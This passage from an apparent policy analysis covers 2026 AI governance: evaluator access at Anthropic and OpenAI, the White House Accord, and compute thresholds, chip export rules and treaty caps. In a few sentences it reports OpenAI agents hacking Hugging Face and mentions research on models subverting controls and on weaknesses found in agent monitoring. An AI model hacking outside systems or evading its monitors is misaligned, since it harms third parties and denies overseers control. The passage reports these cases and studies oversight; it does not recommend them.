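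These sums are hard to connect to any particular clause. Most of the money was for elections, including the 2026 midterms, and the bill's side raised money too. A fundraiser that Bores co-hosted raised about $250,000 for Hochul, whose spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions. Lapowsky's sources also said Hochul's first proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked and that the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording. So she wasn't simply passing on that group's requests, though one source guessed that the attacks on Bores had scared her.

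The companies' later proposals are a better guide to what they believed. OpenAI's 2026 plan calls for federal rules, which OpenAI had also wanted in 2024, but still lets a developer release a model that does badly in its tests. OpenAI therefore probably disagreed with SB 1047 about more than which government should act. Anthropic moved toward the original bills in 2026, when it proposed that government should be able to block or deter dangerous models. Anthropic and the sponsors therefore agree more than the surviving text suggests.

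It is also weak evidence of what the sponsors believed. According to MultiState, Hochul had reportedly threatened a veto, so in December 2025 they were probably choosing between a weaker law and none. After she signed, the alternative to the weaker law was the original act, which the San Francisco Public Press reported would take effect in March 2026 if the legislature failed to pass the amendment in time. The sponsors could have tried to get the stronger law by stalling, but they introduced the amendment as promised. Gounardes still wanted a stronger law. He said he was happy with the outcome but not satisfied that it was "the end of the conversation", and he planned to try again.

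Anthropic also supported the Illinois law, which requires the yearly audits that California and New York left out, so at least one frontier developer was willing to accept more than those two states required.

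## Outside evaluators, and what they may see and report

In September 2026 AI companies began voluntarily promising outside checks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with ongoing, employee-like access inside the company. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. On 29 September Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

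Both promises came after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The outside researchers who investigated the hack got six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

### What the two promises cover

Under Amodei's proposal, embedded evaluators would verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess *alignment*, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. Their alignment assessments would cover the training process as well as finished models. Amodei makes embedding evaluators the first step in a plan to slow AI progress, because a promise to slow down is hard to trust if nobody outside the company can check it.

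*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord gives outside evaluators a narrower job than Amodei's plan does. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the clause, under which they assess whether controls "are operating as intended". If a company set up weak monitoring that worked as designed, an auditor could truthfully report that it was operating as intended.

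Even "auditor or evaluator" covers two different jobs. An auditor normally compares a company's conduct with a standard, while an evaluator investigates what a model does. An accounting firm with a checklist might satisfy the clause, as might researchers who spend months reading training records. Business Standard points out that the Accord doesn't establish a common or government-appointed auditor, or a single testing method. The four layers also don't specify who pays, what the outsider may see, or whether the public learns the results.

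### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as its own risk-assessment teams. The METR employees still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or safety practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

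Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the team's work. Anthropic withholds the architecture for fear of leaks, since the evaluators may also work for other companies. That fear is plausible. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

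Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR's team in the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. Anthropic could truthfully call both METR's and SecureBio's reviews independent, although it can block only SecureBio's.

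### OpenAI's four pilots

On 22 September, OpenAI had set out four areas for outsiders to assess and seven principles for the assessments. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers often accept such delays so that criminals can't exploit a flaw before it is fixed. The case for waiting is weaker when an assessor finds that a company broke a promise.

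On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

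The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI and with the Accord.

| | METR's team at Anthropic | Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Unset |
| Money | Evaluator must not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially | Protocols cover conflicts of interest | Unset |
| What it may see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with three exceptions | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and approved staff | Unset |
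| How long | Continuing | Four months | Unset |
| Whom it tells | Anthropic and the public | OpenAI and the public | Board committee |
| Publication | No veto; redactions in narrow categories | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information | Unset |
| Power to stop training or a release | None announced | None announced | None; board committee makes sure the company fixes problems |

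Altman had promised "employee-like access", but OpenAI's pilots fall well short of it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the first job on Amodei's list. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

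The pilots fit the Accord better. They examine safeguards and monitoring, which is roughly what its third layer requires. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the pilots supported its commitments under that layer, and even thezvi finds that plausible. OpenAI can therefore use the same contracts to satisfy the Accord and still break Altman's promise, although someone who heard both commitments might think they were the same.

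### An engineer with something to report

Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator over lunch that colleagues switched off a monitoring system for a weekend to speed up a training run. Nobody was hurt, and the company hasn't told anyone outside.

At Anthropic, METR's team could probably look for the gap in the company's internal records and ask other staff about it. It could then publish a finding about the company's safety practices. Anthropic might redact some details of the training run, but it couldn't block the finding.

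If an OpenAI engineer wasn't on the list of approved staff, Apollo would have to involve the company before having a substantive conversation with them. Even if the engineer was on the list, Apollo could publish their account only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited the conclusions.

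This rule has a sensible purpose, because people exaggerate over lunch and an evaluator could misunderstand them. Evaluators may also report a refusal, so repeated refusals would start to look bad. But the engineer has to speak up first, knowing that the company may find out. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during outside safety work, and thezvi suggests this could discourage others. The three researchers saw the pilots as a retreat from Altman's promise. They have their own dispute with the company, though Apollo's published terms support much of their criticism.

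At a company that has signed only the Accord, the auditor might not hear what happened, because nothing in the four layers entitles an auditor to talk to engineers. If the auditor did hear, it would report to the board committee, and the public might never learn of it.

### The first reports

METR did several kinds of work at Anthropic in autumn 2026, and Anthropic's control over the resulting text varied widely. For a September test of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through a software connection, under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version.

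For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR had far more access, including private data and interviews with staff. It found that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

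Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say how far those conclusions depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

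His second reason is serious because publishing a method for faster progress could increase the danger that METR was measuring. But it justifies the same redactions as the commercial reason, so an outsider can't tell which one led to a particular redaction. McCandlish also said this assessment was separate from the embedded team, which works under narrower redaction rights. It isn't clear whether the same evidence would have stayed in the report under those rights.

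METR did publish a finding unwelcome to Anthropic the same day. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. OpenAI has allowed criticism too. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents.

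### Why people who disagree could sign the same page

The six executives who signed the Accord were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX), and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Huang and Trump had disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, and both signed it too. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves.

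One explanation is that outside checks are useful however fast one thinks AI should be developed. Amodei wants them so that companies can prove they are slowing down, and Zuckerberg welcomed the Accord because audits should give people more confidence that the technology works as intended. They would then agree on an action for different reasons, like the supporters of the endangered species law in Sunstein's example.

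The other explanation is that the Accord requires too little for anyone to refuse. It creates no legal duty, although Trump called it "morally binding". Anyone opposed to a slowdown could sign without slowing down, because the auditor can't delay a training run. But Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting and didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

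Both explanations are probably partly right. Amodei's proposal seems to include the Accord's third layer and go further, since a company with METR's team in its offices has very likely met that layer, but a company may meet it without giving outsiders anything close to employee-like access. Under both, someone from outside examines the company's safety controls and reports to somebody. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the Accord "advocated similar steps" to his own. That is generous, because the Accord doesn't require the continuing access that makes his version useful for checking a slowdown.

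The core pledges became slightly firmer in December, when the signatories agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then, according to the wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

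These deadlines are in an odd order, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need the standards the auditors would presumably check. Still, anyone can see in January whether a company has hired an auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI already have named evaluators at work or under contract. As of 6 December, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX don't appear to have named theirs. Nvidia's choice may reveal little, because the company mainly supplies chips and its auditor could have less to examine.

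A company could make its promise enforceable, at least until it rewrote the document, by putting it in the safety framework that California requires.

### Bank examiners and financial auditors

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. A bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does, so examiners on the premises have a better chance of noticing reckless behaviour before it hurts the public. The comparison explains well why access matters, though Anthropic admits it is imperfect.

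The comparison with bank examiners fails mainly because METR has less power. Bank examiners work for the state. A bank doesn't choose them and can't dismiss them, and their agency can order it to stop an unsafe practice. Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. The teams also differ in size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier company, whereas large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. METR does have an advantage in publishing its findings, because bank examiners' reports are normally confidential.

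The Accord's auditor looks more like a financial auditor, whom a company also hires and usually pays. But the law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. The Accord doesn't guarantee that an audit will happen or that investors can read the result. Amodei's November essay proposes putting both audits and embedded evaluators into legislation, which would deal with the first problem. A company could still pick a lenient evaluator unless the law had someone else choose.

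Financial auditors also rely on an established set of accounting rules, and a law couldn't give AI evaluators an equivalent. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety, since nobody has settled how to measure loss of control, a gap that Khan also noted. Cotra still values outside evaluators, but thinks researchers can't develop standards if they have to rely on judgments whose evidence they can't see. If she is right, the redactions in METR's November report did more harm than similar gaps in a company's published accounts would, because accountants already broadly agree on how to reach a verdict from the evidence.

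## Compute governance, from export controls to shared limits on training

*Compute governance* refers to policies that try to influence AI through the computing power used to train or run it. Much of its appeal is that AI auditors can count chips, whereas they have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for focusing on compute. It is detectable, because a large training run needs a building full of equipment and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can keep advanced chips from some buyers. It is quantifiable, because a developer can count the operations in a training run. Algorithms are much harder to control, because researchers who change jobs can take what they know to a new employer.

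Because of these properties, a government could track compute to find out who is building powerful models, deny it to a rival country, limit how much anyone uses, or give it to universities.

### Six policies under one label

| Policy | Aim | Trigger | Decider | Obligation | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | Find the models that need scrutiny | Training above a set number of operations | Developer, which does the counting | Test, publish and report | Fines |
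| Chip export control | Keep a rival country's AI behind | Sale of an advanced chip to a listed country or company | Export agency | Don't ship without a licence | Fines, prosecution, blacklisting |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Know who rents large amounts of compute | A large or foreign rental | Cloud provider | Identify the customer and keep records | Penalties for the provider |
| Controls built into chips | Catch smuggling or limit use | Chip moves, or reaches a set number of operations | Whoever issues the chip's digital licence | Prove location, or stop working | Automatic |
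| International cap on training | Stop everyone from training very large models | A planned run above the cap | International body | Don't train the model | Inspections, then sanctions |
| Public compute | Help researchers who can't afford chips | A researcher's application | Public body | Government supplies the compute | Mostly the yearly budget |

The six policies in the table are all called compute governance, but no action is common to all of them. One law can contain two largely unrelated policies. California's SB 53 places duties on companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and also sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Public compute is independent of the other five policies. A state can build a cluster for universities with or without a reporting threshold, and the cluster would conflict with a cap only if someone wanted to use it for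 a training run above the limit.

A verified cap would include much of what a reporting threshold requires, because inspectors can't enforce a limit without learning about the runs that come close to it. But a person can support a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations and oppose any limit on what companies do above it. Customer checks also overlap with export controls. An exporter that has to keep computing power away from Chinese companies must find out who its customers' customers are, but it doesn't need to check a domestic start-up for that purpose.

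Controls built into chips could help enforce either an export ban or a cap on training, but each requires different equipment. US officials can use a location check to find out whether a chip sold to Malaysia is still there. Enforcing a cap requires a meter that records how much training the chip has done. A legislator who votes for location checks has therefore not provided the meter a treaty inspector would need.

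An export ban is compatible with a cap on training, since a US company can refuse to sell chips to China and also keep its own training runs small. The two policies conflict if the cap depends on trade. Ansari describes a proposal by the researcher Haydn Belfield for a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises civilian technology to countries that give up weapons and accept inspections. If a chip treaty made China the same kind of offer, the United States couldn't keep its side of the bargain while banning all chip sales to China.

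### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could apparently still rent access to the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of these chips, as demand fell in China and data centres in neighbouring countries began selling computing power to Chinese customers.

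On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, released a rule to stop this. It took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule applies when a data centre anywhere in the world gives a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, or another listed country, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measures how much work a set of chips can do. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) converts the limit to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

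Suppose a Malaysian data centre has been renting 2,000 H100s to a Chinese AI company since before the rule. It must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. If it instead rents them to an American company and later switches to a Chinese one, it needs permission for the switch, even though the chips haven't moved. An exporter that wants to sell the centre more chips must keep records of how the centre checks its customers. If the centre won't reveal enough about who owns those customers, the exporter must resolve that before shipping.

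BIS decides on licences case by case. Companies that use the chips only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, can avoid the requirement by filing with BIS. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user has a US headquarters or parent and the parties to the sale report it monthly.

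The 750-chip limit makes it very hard to rent enough chips for the largest training runs without a licence, but leaves Chinese companies room to train smaller models. If each H100 performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, 750 of them perform 3 × 10¹⁷. At that rate, a company would need 39 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, about a year to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, and more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ in California's law. A company might rent 700 chips from each of several data centres, but running one job across them would probably make them "linked" and put them over the limit.

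Enforcement is less certain because BIS's authority is in dispute. The agency previously advised that selling computing power as a service didn't fall under its export rules. It also backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that its rules have prohibited such rentals since 2023. A data centre challenging the rule could cite the agency's earlier advice.

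Even the term "export controls" does not specify whether sales are denied by default, so someone who wants a complete ban and someone who wants case-by-case sales can both say they support export controls. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Within one year the same agency made it easier to get permission to sell certain chips to Chinese buyers and harder to rent chips to them outside China.

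The bills before Congress are more specific. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes three that legislators were negotiating to include in a defence bill due to pass by the end of 2026. They would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, restrict the chipmaking equipment China can buy, and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI support all three, although the companies disagree about what should happen to a model that fails a safety test. Supporting the same bills is about as close as company endorsements come to substantive agreement.

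### Which models a threshold catches

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reported. This complicates much of the law on frontier models. The models below that figure included some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, which covers a statement that day by the Anthropic co-founder McCandlish. He said outsiders generally overestimated how much compute the company used.

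Anthropic didn't publish a figure for each model, so the table uses three invented models from a company with several billion dollars in revenue. Most of the Claude models from 2026 would be in the same position as the small or medium model.

| Rule | Line | Small: 8 × 10²⁴ | Medium: 4 × 10²⁵ | Large: 2 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Not automatically | Yes | Yes |
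| Anthropic's plan for a federal law | 10²⁵ | No | Yes | Yes |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | 10²⁶ | No | No | Yes |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | 10²⁶ | No | No | Yes |
| 2025 US export control on model weights | 10²⁶ | No | No | Yes |

The last row shows a control that the United States announced in January 2025 but never enforced. It would have required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains. The November 2026 rule formally abolished it. If it had survived, it would apparently have left out most of the year's Claude models, including some of the best.

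A developer that has trained one model above 10²⁶ still has duties under the state laws. But California's law wouldn't require it to publish a report when it released the medium model, or to tell the state about an incident involving only that model. Anthropic publishes reports on its models anyway, so the gap matters more for a company that would prefer not to.

The gap may already have had an effect. McCandlish said the Hugging Face hack fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10²⁶ compute line. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the hack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That could refer to the size of the model or the amount of harm. Since the law mostly requires reports after someone is hurt, a lower compute line might not have changed the outcome.

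#### Why the line drifts

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early that thresholds depend on the assumption that more capable models come from larger *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He cited growing evidence that gains from larger pretraining were stalling and that companies were turning to models that reason for longer before they answer. That stall has not happened, since the standard measure of pretraining has kept improving at both Anthropic and OpenAI. But his doubt about thresholds has held up well, because much of the recent progress came from better algorithms.

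Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026, just above the European threshold, and about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2027, well below it. To keep covering models with that ability, a legislature would have to lower its threshold every year.

Developers can also shift computing power from training to running models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion to the paper on hardware, suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that samples many answers or reasons at length. None of the thresholds Ansari reviews imposes any duty based on the compute used to run a model. Developers can stay under a threshold in other ways, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of an existing one.

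#### What defenders of thresholds reply

Most defenders of compute thresholds see them as a first screen for deciding which models deserve a closer look, one that can be applied before there is a model to test. The EU's threshold works roughly this way. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, but its developer can argue otherwise, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that it thinks is just as capable. On this view, thresholds need to be combined with capability tests and monitoring after release, a position that Ansari attributes even to researchers sympathetic to thresholds.

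The disclosure weakens this defence because missing a highly capable model is a worse error for a screen than flagging a harmless one. A closer look will clear the harmless model, but nobody will look at the one the screen missed. A screen at 10²⁶ that misses most of a leading developer's models in a year isn't working well, and one at 10²⁵ appears much better.

Anthropic has reached the same conclusion. It called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish thinks the change would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes its training is more efficient, though he can't see their figures. Anthropic deserves some credit for asking for a rule that would cover more of its own models. But one group of experts that Ansari cites recommended raising the European threshold to 10²⁶, with regular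 reviews.

David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's adviser on AI, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ is too low. In October he wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). As chips get cheaper, a start-up will be able to afford a training run that only the largest companies could pay for in 2023. Anthropic's June plan would exempt nearly all start-ups because it also sets minimums for AI revenue or research spending. A bill would mostly answer Sacks's objection only if it included those minimums.

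This reflects a disagreement about why the law should single out "frontier" models. If the danger comes from what a model can do, the law should cover a start-up that trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2028, since better methods could make that model more dangerous than anything on sale in 2024. If the danger comes mainly from models that are ahead of everyone's defences, the start-up's model may be harmless by then, because hospitals and banks will have had years to prepare. People who accept the same compute figures can therefore still disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold.

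Regulators could also measure a different quantity of compute. McCandlish argues that they should look beyond the size of single training runs to what models can do and how fast AI speeds up research. In November 2026, advisers to California's governor made a proposal along these lines. It would require companies to disclose how much computing power they devote to automated AI research and let the state restrict it if it posed a catastrophic risk, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* (2026). Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes this power as a cap on AI that designs its own successors. The proposal would limit training in a sense, but only in one state and only if the legislature enacted it.

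### What hardware can verify today

Every compute threshold in force depends on what developers report. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States can independently confirm how much compute a company used or whether it disclosed all its training runs. Self-reporting is tolerable for a disclosure law, where a false report is itself a violation that a whistleblower might expose, but an agreement between rival governments needs stronger verification.

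Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing limits through hardware. The most practical rely on existing data, such as cloud companies' billing records, which show which chips a customer used and for how long. Software trained on such data has identified AI training jobs with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Customer identity checks need more engineering and coordination, because a customer refused by one provider can split the job among several others.

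Power meters can find large clusters, and infrared images can reveal a hidden data centre by its heat. Neither can distinguish AI training from a climate simulation without other evidence. Both methods also work less well for smaller runs. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, which would hardly stand out in a city.

The most useful tool for enforcing a cap on training would be a meter on the chip that counts operations and perhaps stops the chip at a limit. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, but Nvidia built the counters to find faults, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them. One alternative spreads thousands of small locks across the chip, each of which checks for a valid licence. Another puts a separate processor in a sealed case, where it monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. The case is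 easier to protect than the exposed locks, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published an estimate of how much this design would slow the chip.

None of these designs had a working prototype suitable for a treaty. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely enough. If work had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, inspectors could start relying on such meters sometime between late 2031 and 2034. By then, more countries may have learned to make advanced chips, and the meters are only useful if manufacturers agree to include them.

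A treaty may only need meters that show signs of tampering, which are easier to build than meters nobody can break. Ansari compares securing the meters to nuclear inspection, where seals and cameras don't physically stop a government from diverting material but make it likely that inspectors will notice.

Checks on how people use finished models look more advanced, with some commercial technology already available for 15 of the 20 mechanisms in the September paper. But none of the 20 was adequate against a powerful government running the models itself, which is the case that matters most for a treaty. The ratings in both papers depend a good deal on one researcher's judgment, although a second rater who checked seven of the September ratings agreed exactly on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

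### Treaty proposals for a cap

Some proposed international limits are much stricter than any existing law. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep the hardware where inspectors could check its use.

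This cap would make all three invented models in the earlier table illegal, including the small one that most reporting rules don't cover. The cap also explains why the chip limit is as low as 16. At 400 trillion operations a second each, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while a thousand hidden chips would take a month.

Anthropic's disclosure is also a warning for this kind of treaty, because a fixed cap gets weaker as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, then after three years a model trained within the 10²⁴ cap could match one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today. MIRI's draft would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient or the treaty harder to verify. This would make the cap more durable but the treaty much harder to enforce. The main advantage of governing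 compute is that inspectors can count chips in a warehouse, whereas they would struggle to find out what a mathematician is working on at home.

Ansari describes other designs that rely more on the chips themselves. A group led by Ramiah proposes a "Global Compute Pause Button", with chip-enforced limits on operations, offline licences and a chip registry. Belfield would combine domestic rules based on compute with an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. These proposals all depend on verification tools that aren't yet good enough for a treaty. MIRI's approach of gathering the chips into monitored buildings needs less new hardware but requires governments to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

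### Does denying chips to China help a shared cap?

Amodei argues that export controls would give American companies a larger lead over China, which would let them be careful. In the plan he published on 30 November 2026, he called for blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and ending Chinese remote access to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Trump has argued for lighter rules at home because China might catch up, so a secure lead would weaken one of the main objections to domestic regulation.

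This is a good argument for caution by one country. A mutual cap is a different matter, because it needs China's consent and also Washington's. A simple model shows how chip controls could affect each. Suppose a race to superintelligence ends in catastrophe with probability d, which both countries value at −100. Otherwise the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0. A cap is worth 40 to each country. If the chance that the United States wins a race without a catastrophe is p, then it should prefer the cap when

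(1 − d) × 100p − 100d < 40

and China should prefer the cap when the same holds with 1 − p in place of p.

| | Even race (p = 50%) | US far ahead (p = 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| US prefers a cap if the chance of catastrophe is above | 7% | 22% |
| China prefers a cap if the chance of catastrophe is above | 7% | 0% |

In this model, effective chip controls make China more willing to accept a cap, because it expects to lose the race anyway, and make the United States less willing, because it expects to win. American officials who put the chance of catastrophe at 15% would accept a cap if the race were even but refuse one if the United States had a large lead.

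The result changes if the cap preserves the American lead. Suppose such a cap is worth 60 to the United States and 20 to China. The United States would sign if it put the chance of catastrophe above 11%, and China would still gain from signing if both sides agreed that China was losing. But if Chinese leaders expected their own chip industry to catch up and give them an even chance of winning, they would refuse to sign unless they put the chance of catastrophe above 20%. These numbers are invented, and governments don't bargain this neatly, but the example suggests that a cap could fail because the two sides disagree about who is winning, even when they agree about the danger.

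The current gap in hardware between the United States and China looks large. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. The estimate compares two sites, not two countries, but the gap gives Washington something to offer, because a promise to sell chips is worth more to a buyer who can't get them elsewhere.

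Denying China chips probably does the most damage to verification. Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend chips, which American law cannot require to carry a meter. Each Chinese data centre that switches from Nvidia to Huawei is harder to reach with American controls, and a lasting ban gives Chinese companies a strong reason to switch. Supporters of the ban can reply that China would build its own chip industry regardless, and that restricting chipmaking equipment slows it down. If so, the equipment restrictions do more for a future cap than the chip ban does, because they keep production in fewer places for longer.

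Someone who wants a cap could therefore support strong controls as leverage, if the government were willing to trade them away. The three bills in Congress, as The Business Times describes them, don't offer China anything in return for accepting limits. The ban on Blackwell chips would expire after 18 months, which would give negotiators a date to work towards. But a supporter who wants the United States to stay ahead indefinitely would renew it then, while one who wants a treaty might offer to let it lapse in return for inspections at sites like Horinger.

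## Pausing if AI becomes dangerous, and who would decide that it has

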